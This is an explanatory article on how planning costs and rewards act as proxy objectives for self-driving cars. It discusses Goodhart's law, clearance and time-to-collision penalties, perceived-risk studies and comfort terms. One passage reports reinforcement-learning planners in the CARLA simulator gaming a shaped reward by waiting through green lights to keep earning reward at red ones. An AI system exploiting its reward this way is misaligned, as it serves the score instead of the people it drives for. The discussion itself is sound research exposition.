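# Proxy Objectives in Autonomous Driving: How Planning Costs Stand In for Good Driving

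## Planning costs as proxies for driving quality

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. Many planners consider a range of possible trajectories (sequences of positions, headings and speeds) and compute a number for each from quantities such as distance from obstacles, sideways acceleration and progress along the route. They then choose the trajectory with the best number. Engineers call this number a planning cost when lower is better, and a score or reward when higher is better.

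Designers intend a planning cost to rank safe, comfortable and considerate driving above the alternatives. No formula captures everything that passengers, pedestrians and other drivers want from a car, so the cost is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the planner optimises in place of driving quality. If the planner optimises this proxy hard enough, its score can improve even as the quality of its driving declines.

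### The planning loop

Planning is one step in a loop that the car repeats while driving. A perception module uses data from cameras and other sensors to estimate where the road, other vehicles and pedestrians are, and a prediction module estimates where those that are moving will go next. The planner then proposes trajectories for the ego vehicle (the vehicle it is planning for), scores them, and passes the best-scoring one to a controller, which turns it into steering, acceleration and braking. The planner soon starts again with new sensor data, so the car usually executes only the first part of each plan.

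Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into route planning, which finds a way across the map; behaviour planning, which decides whether to follow, change lanes or yield; and trajectory planning, which works out the motion. They write trajectory planning as an optimal control problem in which the planner chooses the controls that minimise the sum of a cost J over all time steps, plus a cost on the final state. The solution must respect the vehicle's dynamics and the limits on its state and controls, and every state must lie in obstacle-free space. A designer can therefore express a goal as a constraint, which rules out any trajectory that violates it, or as a term in J, which is weighed against the other terms.

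Other planners generate a set of candidate trajectories and rank them. In *CLOVER* (2026), one network proposes trajectories of eight future poses at half-second intervals, and a second network, the scorer, predicts how well each would do on the components of a driving benchmark. The scorer determines which trajectory the car follows, but only from those the first network proposes.

A toy example in Li and Yang (2023), *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, shows how much a driving decision depends on the utilities assigned to its outcomes. Planning here means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. A car approaches a traffic cone without knowing exactly where it stands. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the car's path and 0 if it is not, while braking hard to a stop has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The car therefore drives on whenever it estimates the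 chance of hitting the cone at below one half. That may be tolerable for a cone but would be unacceptable for a child. Changing only the collision utility, from −10 to −10,000, makes the car brake as soon as the chance exceeds one in two thousand.

### Costs, rewards and metrics

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) explains why planning costs, training rewards and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object. Each uses a function G that assigns a single number to a whole drive, and a planner's worth is the expected value of G over the drives it produces. Control engineers call this number a cost and minimise it, utility theorists call it utility, and reinforcement learning researchers call it the return, which is the sum of the rewards at every step. A flaw in G has the same consequence under any name, so *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement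 Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) extends its criticisms of driving rewards to the objective functions of conventional modular planners.

Driving research sometimes uses the same kind of function to plan and to measure driving quality. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners on recorded traffic scenes, uses the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) as its main score. The Predictive Driver Model was a rule-based planner that generated proposals and chose the one with the highest score. According to *MomADv2* (2026), NAVSIM adopted that style of scoring function as its metric. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse, with benchmark scores increasingly used as training rewards and as the criterion by which planners select trajectories.

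Not every planner has an explicit cost. Imitation learning (IL) trains a network to copy recorded drivers. Its plainest form, behaviour cloning, is the dominant way to train driving policies, according to *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a planner try out behaviour, usually in simulation, and adjusts the planner to raise a reward. Imitation still uses a proxy, even though nobody has to write down what good driving is, because the network is trained to minimise its distance from the recorded trajectory. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that two trajectories can be about equally far from the expert's while one brakes and accelerates needlessly and the other is smooth.

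The meaning of a score also depends on how the evaluator obtains it. Open-loop evaluation judges one plan against a recording. In NAVSIM, for example, a simulated car follows the plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Closed-loop evaluation lets the planner keep driving and replan from wherever its actions lead. This matters because errors can compound. Yang and colleagues illustrate how a minor deviation from the lane centre can grow until the vehicle leaves the drivable area, which evaluating only the first plan would miss.

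### What designers can measure

Knox and colleagues list what a complete G for driving would have to include: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car, such as pollution and road upkeep. Stakeholders range from passengers and manufacturers to cyclists and nearby residents, and how much each group's interests count varies with the region and the use of the vehicle. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a given G conforms to all these interests.

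Designers therefore use terms that software can compute. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the usual terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and their examples show how loosely a term can fit its category. Many rewards measure progress by the distance travelled or the speed in the current time step, so an agent can collect the reward while driving away from its destination. Straight-line distance to the goal is an imperfect remedy because roads bend, and Abouelazm and colleagues prefer distance covered along the route. That is a better proxy, but it still does not distinguish a car that waits for a pedestrian from one that is needlessly slow.

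### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. The better-known later version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use "Goodhart's law" for any case in which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms.

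Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the option with the highest proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for a large error, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In a car, a planner that picks the candidate with the largest estimated clearance (the distance between the car's outline and the nearest obstacle) will tend to pick one whose clearance the sensors have overestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, by Bayesian reasoning. The two positions are compatible because a planner can discount a high score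 for the noise it probably contains, and so avoid being too confident in its choice, even though it can't remove the noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into states unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In ordinary driving, leaving more room beside a row of parked cars is safer, but a planner that maximises that room ends up in the oncoming lane. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal case harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation grows stronger.

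Causal Goodhart requires intervening on a measure as well as selecting on it. The intervention can break the causal link that made the measure informative. Careful drivers look far ahead, so they brake gently and seldom crash. A planner that merely limits how abruptly it brakes will also brake gently, but without looking any further ahead.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other parties with their own goals. If a car always gives way to preserve its clearance, drivers who have noticed this can cut in front of it at will.

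Manheim and Garrabrant describe mechanisms that can make a proxy fail, but these don't imply that every proxy does. Experiments are needed to tell whether a mechanism operates in a given planner, and how strongly. For instance, Zhu and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, some planners scored higher on the benchmark but complied less with the direction of traffic, while another, NoRD, improved on both.

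### Measuring outcomes and prescribing behaviour

Some terms are more exposed to this problem than others. Knox and colleagues distinguish terms that measure outcomes from terms that prescribe behaviour. Collisions and arrival time are outcomes, which people care about for their own sake. Keeping to the lane centre, staying far from other cars, not changing lanes and steering straight are behaviours that designers expect to lead to good outcomes. Knox and colleagues found published work that rewarded each of these behaviours, although the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning advise designers to specify what they want achieved and leave the method to the learner.

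Designers use reward shaping despite advice against it because much of what makes a drive good or bad is known only at the end. A learner that gets no reward until then has great difficulty working out which of its thousands of actions deserve the credit. Shaping adds a second reward to the true one, for behaviour thought to lead to good outcomes. It is safe in the technical sense if it has a guarantee such as policy invariance, which means that the same policies are optimal with or without the shaping reward. Without such a guarantee, shaping can mislead both the learner and the designer, because training may speed up while the best attainable driving gets worse.

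Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes. In ordinary traffic it discourages weaving, but it also discourages the car from moving to a lane farther from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that passing the pedestrian in the near lane has a true cost of 3, mostly risk, and that moving over has a true cost of 1, mostly time, so the car should move over. A lane-change penalty of 4 makes the totals 3 and 5, so the planner stays in the near lane. This minimises its planning cost but triples the true cost. In general, a behaviour term makes the driving worse whenever the planner saves more on that term than it adds in true cost.

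Outcome terms can conflict in the same way. For example, penalizing fuel cost makes a planner less likely to accelerate, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues reply that trading one true outcome against another can raise overall utility. If fuel and collisions are both weighted correctly, the benefit of avoiding a collision far outweighs the fuel cost, and stakeholders would endorse any sacrifice the planner does make. Sacrificing an outcome for a gain on a shaping term lacks this justification, because nobody wanted the shaped behaviour for its own sake.

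The reply holds only if the weights are correct and each outcome term measures its outcome properly. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the simplest collision term in the literature as a fixed penalty, which counts a low-speed scrape the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Measuring outcomes removes one source of error from the objective, but a planner that optimises such a term can still go wrong, even without any shaping.

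Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained planners in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the reward function of an earlier planner called Roach. Among other things, this function rewards the car at every step for matching a desired speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects reward continuously. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green for a short time, and some planners learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the planner eventually stopped doing this, but the final planner still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

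The alternative that Jaeger and colleagues propose rewards the share of the route completed in each step, multiplied by penalty factors for offences such as speeding, and ends the episode at a collision. In their words, it "only specifies what to do, not how to do it". The comparison between the two rewards depended on the size of the mini-batch, the number of samples behind each update of the network:

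| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

The driving score here is the simulator's own metric, which takes route completion and reduces it for every infraction. At the smaller size, the dense hints from shaping helped, as its defenders say they do, while the simpler reward gave the learner too little guidance. At the larger size, the planner with the shaped reward got stuck. On many routes it did not drive at all, which scored well for position and orientation but poorly for speed. Jaeger and colleagues treat both this and the waiting at green lights as local optima, where learning stalls short of the best attainable reward. The results therefore show that behaviour terms can leave a learner stuck in a local optimum, but they do not establish that the highest-scoring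 policy under the Roach reward drives badly.

### Is clearance an outcome?

The distinction is harder to apply to clearance. Knox and colleagues count rewards for increasing the distance from other vehicles as shaping, and there is a good case for this. A car that passes a parked van with thirty centimetres to spare has still avoided a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a small distance does not necessarily indicate a critical situation, whereas a small time-to-collision (the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion) is a distinctive sign of one. The expected-utility view strengthens the case, because a planner that represents its own uncertainty about where things are already assigns a higher chance of collision to a closer path. A penalty on collisions alone would therefore keep it away from obstacles, and a separate clearance term would count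 the same risk twice.

Knox and colleagues include passengers' experience and the effects on pedestrians and cyclists among the goals of driving. They suggest that a reward should account for "illusions of danger", such as braking safely but later than a human would. Passing a cyclist at arm's length creates the same problem. Even if the planner has ruled out contact, the cyclist can't know that and is frightened.

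One way to separate the two roles is to ask whether anyone would still want the distance if the risk of contact were zero. People would still want a car to keep its distance from a cyclist, but they would have no reason to want it in the centre of its lane, except perhaps to reassure the passengers. Li and Yang's example is more like the lane centre. Their car passes close between two cones without touching either, and the closeness still adds to the cost of the plan. Cones, unlike a cyclist, cannot be made uneasy, so the cost can only stand for the chance of a collision or the unease of the people in the car.

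Clearance matters partly because it lowers the risk of collision and partly because people are uncomfortable when a car passes close to them, and the balance between the two varies with the obstacle. The clearance needed for safety depends on how far off the sensors and the controller may be. People's discomfort depends on who they are and how fast the car passes, and it presumably fades at some distance beyond which nobody notices the car. A cost term computed from distance alone gives a traffic cone and a cyclist the same value at the same distance. Unless the designer caps it, the term also keeps favouring extra distance that neither safety nor courtesy requires.

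## Obstacle clearance as a proxy for safety

### From outlines to a penalty

To compute clearance, a planner represents the ego vehicle and each obstacle by a simple outline, typically a rectangle seen from above. It places the ego vehicle's outline at each pose of a candidate trajectory, and the obstacle's outline at the position the prediction module outputs for that moment. The clearance is the shortest distance between the two outlines. A penalty function turns this distance into a cost, and the planner either sums the costs over all obstacles and time steps or keeps only the largest.

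Each step can introduce small errors. If the front corner of the car is 3.5 m ahead of the rear axle, a heading error of two degrees moves that corner 12 cm sideways. Checking distance only at intervals can also miss a collision. A car 4.5 m long needs about 5 m to drive completely through a pedestrian, and at 14 m/s it travels 7 m in half a second. With poses half a second apart, the planner could find a metre of clearance both before and after the impact, so it also has to check positions in between.

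A planner can only estimate where an obstacle will be. The simplest prediction assumes that all road users keep their current velocity, while trained predictors produce several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang et al., 2025) compares every candidate trajectory with every predicted one. It applies one penalty to pairs that collide, another to pairs that come too close, and none to the rest, then weights the penalties by the probability of each predicted trajectory.

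### The shape of the penalty

Designers have many alternatives to this step-shaped penalty. In the table below, d is the clearance in metres, m is a margin the designer chooses, and w is a weight. The last column shows the resulting clearance if each extra metre adds s to the planner's other costs, for example by lengthening the path. It assumes that w is large enough for the planner to keep some distance.

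| Form | Cost | At contact | Far away | Clearance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | w if d < m, otherwise 0 | w | 0 | m |
| Hinge | w · max(0, m − d) | w · m | 0 | m |
| Quadratic hinge | w · max(0, m − d)² | w · m² | 0 | m − s/(2w) |
| Inverse distance | w/d | unlimited | small, never 0 | √(w/s) |
| Exponential | w · e^(−d/D) | w | small, never 0 | D · ln(w/(D·s)) |
| Hard constraint | none, but d ≥ m | forbidden | 0 | m |
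| Probabilistic margin | none, but chance of contact ≤ ε | forbidden | 0 | z · σ |

D sets how quickly the exponential cost fades. In the last row, σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimated clearance, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the permitted chance ε.

With a plain hinge penalty, the planner stops exactly at the margin if the penalty's weight w exceeds s, the rate at which other costs fall as the car moves closer to the obstacle. If w is smaller than s, the planner keeps moving closer until a separate collision penalty stops it. A quadratic hinge is almost flat near the margin, so the planner always ends up slightly inside it. An inverse-distance penalty, the usual example of a potential field that repels the car from obstacles, grows without limit as the car nears contact, but it never falls to zero at any distance. Doubling the clearance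 under this penalty takes four times the weight.

*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) describes an exponential cost for stationary obstacles that also depends on speed. The cost is the energy of a crash, ½Mv², multiplied by e^(−r/D), where r is the distance to the obstacle and the exponential factor has a minimum of 0.001. Beyond about 7D, the cost no longer depends on distance, but it still rises with speed.

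### What distance leaves out

Suppose a car passes a parked van at 3 m/s with 1 m to spare, and later passes a cyclist at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) with the same gap. A penalty based only on distance is the same for both. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a little over 2 m to stop from the lower speed and 23 m from the higher one. A collision would also be much worse at the higher speed. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a collision penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed, which would be about 21 times larger at 14 m/s than at 3 m/s.

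Even a cost that includes speed can undercount the risk to people outside the car. He and colleagues compared their own model with an adapted version of an earlier one, which for moving neighbours uses the energy ½M(βΔv)², where M is the mass of the ego vehicle, Δv is the relative speed and β is the neighbour's share of the two vehicles' combined mass. If the two stuck together on impact, βΔv would be the ego vehicle's change in speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The car's speed changes by only 0.5 m/s, and the formula gives just under 200 joules. Hitting the van at 3 m/s, with the van treated as immovable, gives 6,750 joules. That is about 35 times as much, even though the collision with the cyclist would change the cyclist's speed by 8.5 m/s. He and colleagues adapted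 the formula to predict what drivers feel in motorway traffic, where the vehicles have more similar masses. In a planner for city driving, it would mostly count harm to the people inside the car.

How much extra room people think a cyclist should get is less clear. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, participants positioned an automated vehicle between two other road users. When these were a cyclist and a car with one occupant, participants left the cyclist slightly more space, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.088). The number of people in the car had a clearer effect. As it increased, participants moved the automated vehicle away from the car and closer to the cyclist.

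Obstacle clearance also doesn't account for right of way. A car waiting at a stop line may be as close to the ego vehicle's path as one that is about to cross it, but only the second calls for braking. Pedestrians pay attention to this difference. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an earlier virtual-reality experiment in Leeds, with 20 participants, in which the time gap and whether the automated vehicle yielded most influenced crossing behaviour.

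Clearance is also defined only for obstacles that the perception module has detected. A child about to step out from behind the parked van is undetected and so adds nothing to the cost. At 3 m/s the car could probably stop in time. The best reason to pass a van slowly may therefore be that someone could be hidden behind it, and distance to the van is a poor measure of that risk.

### Time-to-collision

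Time-to-collision (TTC), which *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) traces to Hayward in 1972, accounts for speed as well as distance. When one vehicle is directly ahead of another, TTC is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 14 m/s, 20 m behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, has a TTC of 2.2 seconds. A car travelling at 3 m/s, 20 m from a parked van in its path, has a TTC of 6.7 seconds.

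A typical time-to-collision (TTC) reward, as Abouelazm and colleagues describe it, is zero above a critical threshold. Below the threshold, the reward is either a fixed penalty or one proportional to 1/TTC, which grows as the collision approaches. The inverse form has some basis in perception, because 1/TTC tracks how quickly an obstacle expands in the driver's view. The threshold is harder to justify. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) compares a commonly used threshold of 1.5 seconds with one of 1.15 seconds, which other researchers obtained by clustering TTC values from conflict zones, and concludes that thresholds are specific to the site and study.

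TTC distinguishes the van from the cyclist during the approach, but not during the pass. Once the car has steered far enough aside, the extrapolated paths no longer meet, and TTC is infinite for both. Two vehicles travelling side by side at equal speed also have an infinite TTC, whether they are 2 m or 10 cm apart. A planner that used TTC as its only safety term could therefore keep driving right beside a lorry at the same speed without penalty. If the lorry then drifted sideways at 0.5 m/s across a gap of 20 cm, TTC would drop from infinity to 0.4 seconds, leaving little time to respond.

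TTC has the same problem when one car follows another closely at the same speed, since it stays infinite until the car in front starts to brake. TTC also doesn't measure how severe a collision would be. A gap of 1 m closing at 1 m/s and a gap of 20 m closing at 20 m/s both give a TTC of one second, but the first might end in a dented bumper and the second in a death.

The model that He and colleagues proposed in 2023 measures risk by how much the ego vehicle would have to change its velocity to leave a collision course. Another vehicle is on a collision course with it if that vehicle keeps the same bearing and comes closer. A car being overtaken in the next lane does not meet this condition, so it contributes no risk by this measure alone, yet drivers still edge away from it. To account for this, the model gives each vehicle an additional "imaginary velocity" towards the other, which represents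 a possible swerve or imprecise steering. Risk can then be positive even if the vehicles' present paths never cross.

A planner can use time to collision (TTC) for objects ahead and clearance for objects alongside. Together they cover more situations than either term alone, but they still don't account for right of way or hidden road users.

### Driving at the margin

With a hard constraint or a hinge penalty, an optimising planner puts the car exactly at the margin whenever more room would worsen another part of the objective, which leaves little room for error in the estimated clearance. Suppose the margin is 0.5 m and the estimate has a zero-mean, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The chance that the true clearance is zero or less is then about 0.6%, and it rises to nearly 7% with a margin of 0.3 m. The same error hardly matters at 1.5 m, but the planner will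 not leave that much room if passing closer saves time.

Human drivers seldom treat a minimum distance as a target. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) used a camera on a bicycle and measured a mean passing distance of 1.69 m and a minimum of 0.88 m. It describes the closest pass as probably too close to avoid a collision if either party had swerved. In a simulator experiment reported in *Enhancing Cyclist Safety in the EU*, by Sapienza and Bazilinskyy, drivers left 3.4 m on average when traffic did not constrain them, more than twice the 1.5 m the paper gives as the legal minimum. If a designer sets the threshold of a hinge penalty at 1.5 m, the planner can obey the rule on every pass and still leave cyclists much less room than these drivers did.

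A probabilistic margin accounts for error in the estimated clearance. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, limiting the chance of contact to one in a thousand requires an estimated clearance of 0.62 m, and limiting it to one in a million requires 0.95 m. These figures hold only if the errors are normally distributed. If the perception module fails to detect a cyclist once in ten thousand passes, the one-in-a-million calculation no longer describes the actual risk, and no margin would help because there is no outline to measure from.

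### Freezing and drifting

Wider margins can also make a planner too cautious, especially when it looks several seconds ahead. Suppose that uncertainty about a cyclist's sideways position grows by 0.3 m for each second of prediction. Three seconds ahead, the combined standard deviation is about 0.92 m, and a one-in-a-thousand limit requires 2.85 m of clearance. On a narrow road, there may be no overtaking trajectory with that much clearance. By the time the car reached the cyclist, new sensor data would reduce the uncertainty and 0.62 m would meet the same limit, but a planner that requires the full margin in advance never starts to overtake.

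Robotics researchers call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) defines it as a situation in which the collision-avoidance module finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision, so the robot halts or oscillates. The best-known treatment is Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause's *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), on navigation in dense crowds. One cause is that cautious predictions of many people's movements cover all the free space between them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument from this line of work that even perfect prediction of each individual would not solve the problem, because the planner also needs a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid one another.

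A planner that treats its forecast as fixed can get stuck when merging into heavy traffic. Suppose the gaps between cars are 8 m long and the ego vehicle needs 10 m, including its margins. An accurate forecast that leaves out the ego vehicle's influence on other drivers shows 8 m gaps for as long as the queue lasts, so the planner waits. A human driver edges towards the lane until someone lets them in. The planner cannot find this gap because it opens only in response to a driver starting to merge.

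Later methods differ in how much they rely on cooperation. *Frozone* doesn't rely on it and instead tries to keep the robot away from places where it is likely to freeze, but it is designed for moderately dense crowds of up to one person per square metre. *CoMet* (2021) estimates how cohesive each group of pedestrians is. The robot steers around groups where it can and otherwise goes through the least cohesive one. This avoids freezing, though the people in that group might reasonably object.

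For cars, Distelzweig and colleagues model the interaction as a game. Their planner starts with separate forecasts for the other road users and a set of candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. Each participant in turn gives more weight to the trajectories that score well against everyone else's current weights, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. A forecast can therefore change to show another driver making room. If the other cars' observed movements don't fit the revised forecast better than the original, the planner revises less and drives more cautiously. Distelzweig and colleagues report an 11% improvement over the best existing planners on simulated lane changes that require interaction. But a program decides whether the simulated drivers yield, so the result doesn't show how often real drivers would.

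Hesitation isn't always a fault. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports an online survey about a low-speed autonomous cart. When a pedestrian approached at right angles to the cart, respondents rated it safer for the cart to stop or slow down than to change its path sideways. A clearance term that favours going around the pedestrian would therefore preserve the distance but make people feel less safe.

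An inverse-distance penalty can also push a car away from parked cars and into the oncoming lane, as in extremal Goodhart. A visible oncoming car adds a penalty on the other side, but if a bend or hill crest hides that car, nothing in the clearance term opposes the drift. Human drivers balance clearance on both sides. In *Modelling overtaking strategy and lateral distance in car-to-cyclist overtaking on rural roads*, 37 drivers overtook cyclists 259 times in a simulator with oncoming traffic, and the position of the oncoming vehicle was among the main influences on how much room they left. Whether a car should briefly leave its lane to create a buffer, as people may well prefer, depends on much more than its distance from the obstacle.

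### Clearance and perceived risk

Experiments can test how well clearance tracks how safe people feel more easily than how well it tracks crash risk. *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers* (Rasch, Moll and colleagues, 2022) covers overtaking from both the driver's and the cyclist's side. In Sweden, 18 drivers on a test track overtook a robot cyclist, sometimes with an inflatable car coming towards them, and rated their discomfort. In Spain, eight young men cycled on rural roads and pressed a button after each real overtake to show how risky it had felt. The researchers fitted the same statistical model to about 100 manoeuvres from each experiment.

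Cyclists felt less at risk with more clearance and lower speeds, and no other factor had a clear effect. Drivers' discomfort depended on whether there was an oncoming car and how soon it would arrive, while the room they left the cyclist had no clear effect. A planner tuned only on the comfort of people in the car could therefore pass cyclists too closely without lowering its comfort ratings.

Dividing the median speed coefficient from the cyclists' results (0.23 per m/s) by the clearance coefficient (4.00 per metre) implies that cyclists need about 6 cm more clearance for each additional metre per second to feel equally safe. Passing at 80 km/h instead of 50 km/h would take roughly an extra half metre. This is close to the step in the Australian rules that Rasch and colleagues cite, which require 1 m at speed limits up to 60 km/h and 1.5 m above. The estimate is suggestive at best, because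 there were only eight cyclists and both coefficients have wide uncertainty. Still, a cost that ignores speed assumes that faster passes need no extra clearance, which the data contradict.

Sapienza and Bazilinskyy isolated the effect of distance by keeping speed fixed. They showed people videos of a car overtaking a cyclist at 30 km/h, with 0.8, 1.6 or 2.4 m between them, and asked viewers to hold down a key whenever they felt uncomfortable. Among the 120 participants kept from an initial 200, discomfort was highest and lasted longest at 0.8 m, and was lowest at 2.4 m. The videos contained no oncoming traffic, which had worried the Swedish drivers, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the Swedish one, even though the viewers held driving licences and saw the scene from the driver's position. Viewers also underestimated the distances, particularly the wider ones. The experiment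 did not identify a distance beyond which extra room makes no difference, which a designer would need to set the margin of a hinge.

Results for people inside the car suggest that perceived risk rises gradually as the gap shrinks, with no sharp threshold. In a simulator study of motorway merging by He and colleagues, a regression found that perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, falls by 2.473 times the natural logarithm of the smallest gap. Halving the gap adds about 1.7 points, whether from 20 m to 10 m or from 10 m to 5 m. At the same gap, a merging car that brakes at 8 m/s² adds 1.2 points more than one that brakes at 2 m/s².

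In the largest study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 2,164 people watched short clips of automated motorway driving and rated the most dangerous moment in each, giving 141,628 ratings in total. From these, the researchers reconstructed how perceived risk rose and fell during 105 events, then trained a neural network to predict the curve from the vehicles' motion. On events not used in training, the network's typical error was 0.51 points on a ten-point scale. Two formula-based models of perceived risk, calibrated on the same events, had errors of 1.62 and 2.12. A flexible network should fit better, and the curves were themselves estimates, but the size of the difference suggests that the formulas omit much of what people react to.

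The network relied more on closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision while risk was rising, and more on spacing and speed while it was falling. At medium risk, closing speed and required braking had a combined share of 0.43 when risk was steady and 0.58 when it was rising. A term with a fixed weight on distance cannot reproduce this shift. It also matters how the planner combines distances over time. A clip of close following and a clip of sudden braking had similar peak risk, at 5.4 and 5.1, but average risk was 5.4 in the first and 2.8 in the second. A planner that counts only the worst moment would score the two clips as nearly equal, but one that adds up the cost at every step would not. If the following car in the first clip was matching the speed of the car ahead, TTC would also have missed most of the risk viewers felt.

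Chen, Tu and Xing (2025), in *Study on Occupants' Perceived Risk in Overtaking Scenarios*, found a similar mixture in real-world driving, where occupants' perceived risk was significantly related to TTC, time headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed) and risk in the areas beside the car. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), a crowdsourced study of minor accidents involving automated cars, ratings of riskiness were much more strongly related to how dangerous participants thought an accident would be (a standardised coefficient of 0.77) than to how likely they thought it was (0.30). Clearance mainly indicates how likely an accident is, which was the weaker predictor of perceived risk in this study.

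Fitting a clearance term to people's ratings would bring the cost closer to how safe they feel, but people can be wrong about their safety. *Cars overtaking cyclists on different urban road types*, by von Stülpnagel, Hologa and Riach, compared how safely cyclists expected cars to pass on various kinds of street with measured passing distances, and the two did not match. Monash University's *Perception vs reality* describes 72 simulated rides in which researchers monitored cyclists' brain activity. Cyclists often felt relieved once a car had overtaken them, even though vehicles behind still posed a danger. If a planner in one of those vehicles relied on the cyclist's sense of risk, it would permit a closer pass while the cyclist was still in danger.

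## Lateral acceleration and jerk as proxies for comfort

Planners usually represent passenger comfort, which clearance terms don't measure, by acceleration and by jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Passengers feel acceleration as a push from the seat or seat belt, and jerk as how suddenly the push starts or stops. Comfort is an outcome under the distinction Knox and colleagues draw between outcomes and behaviour. Acceleration and jerk are only two of its causes, but a planner can compute them directly from a trajectory.

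### Acceleration in a bend

A car that rounds a bend at constant speed still accelerates, because its direction changes. If its speed is v and the radius of its path is R, it turns through v/R radians every second. The velocity keeps its length but swings through that angle, so it changes sideways at a rate of v times v/R. The lateral acceleration is therefore

a = v²/R = v²κ,

where κ is the curvature of the path, equal to 1/R. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, this gives 2.0 m/s² at 10 m/s and 2.9 m/s² at 12 m/s. To get back to 2.0 m/s² without slowing down, the faster car would need a radius of 72 m.

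Lateral jerk depends on how abruptly the bend begins. At constant speed v, it equals v³ times the change in curvature per metre of path. If the path goes from straight to a 50 m radius over 10 m, the jerk is 2.0 m/s³ at 10 m/s and 3.5 m/s³ at 12 m/s.

These formulas are incomplete even as measures of physical motion. On a road banked into the bend at 4%, gravity cancels about 0.4 m/s² of the sideways push. Soft suspension increases the push by letting the car's body lean outwards.

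### Lane changes and swerves

To move sideways on a straight road, a car has to accelerate towards its new position and then in the opposite direction to stop moving sideways. A simple model of this is one sine cycle of acceleration, a(t) = A sin(2πt/T), where A is the peak and T is the duration. Integrating once gives a sideways speed of (AT/2π)(1 − cos(2πt/T)), which is zero at the start and at the end. Integrating again over the whole manoeuvre gives a sideways shift of y = AT²/2π. The peak acceleration for a given shift is therefore

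A = 2πy/T²,

and the peak jerk is 4π²y/T³. Moving 1 m sideways in 3 seconds takes only 0.7 m/s², whereas moving 1 m in 1 second takes 6.3 m/s². An ordinary lane change of 3.5 m in 5 seconds takes 0.9 m/s².

A designer who looked only at lane changes might reasonably set a hard limit of 1 m/s² on lateral acceleration. With this limit, a shift of 1 m takes at least 2.5 seconds. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s, and the car needs half a second to react. Including the reaction time, the car travels 42 m before it has moved 1 m aside under the limit, compared with 21 m for a one-second swerve and 23 m for braking to a stop at 6 m/s². If the pedestrian is 22 m away and the space beside them is free, only the swerve would avoid a collision, and the limit rules it out even though tyres on a dry road can usually provide enough grip.

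A weighted cost does not have this problem, as long as the cost of a collision outweighs the discomfort of the swerve. Another solution is separate rules for emergencies. *UN Regulation No. 79* (United Nations, 2019) covers the approval of steering equipment, including automatic steering. An amendment published by UNECE (2018), the UN's economic commission for Europe, separately defines the "Emergency Steering Function".

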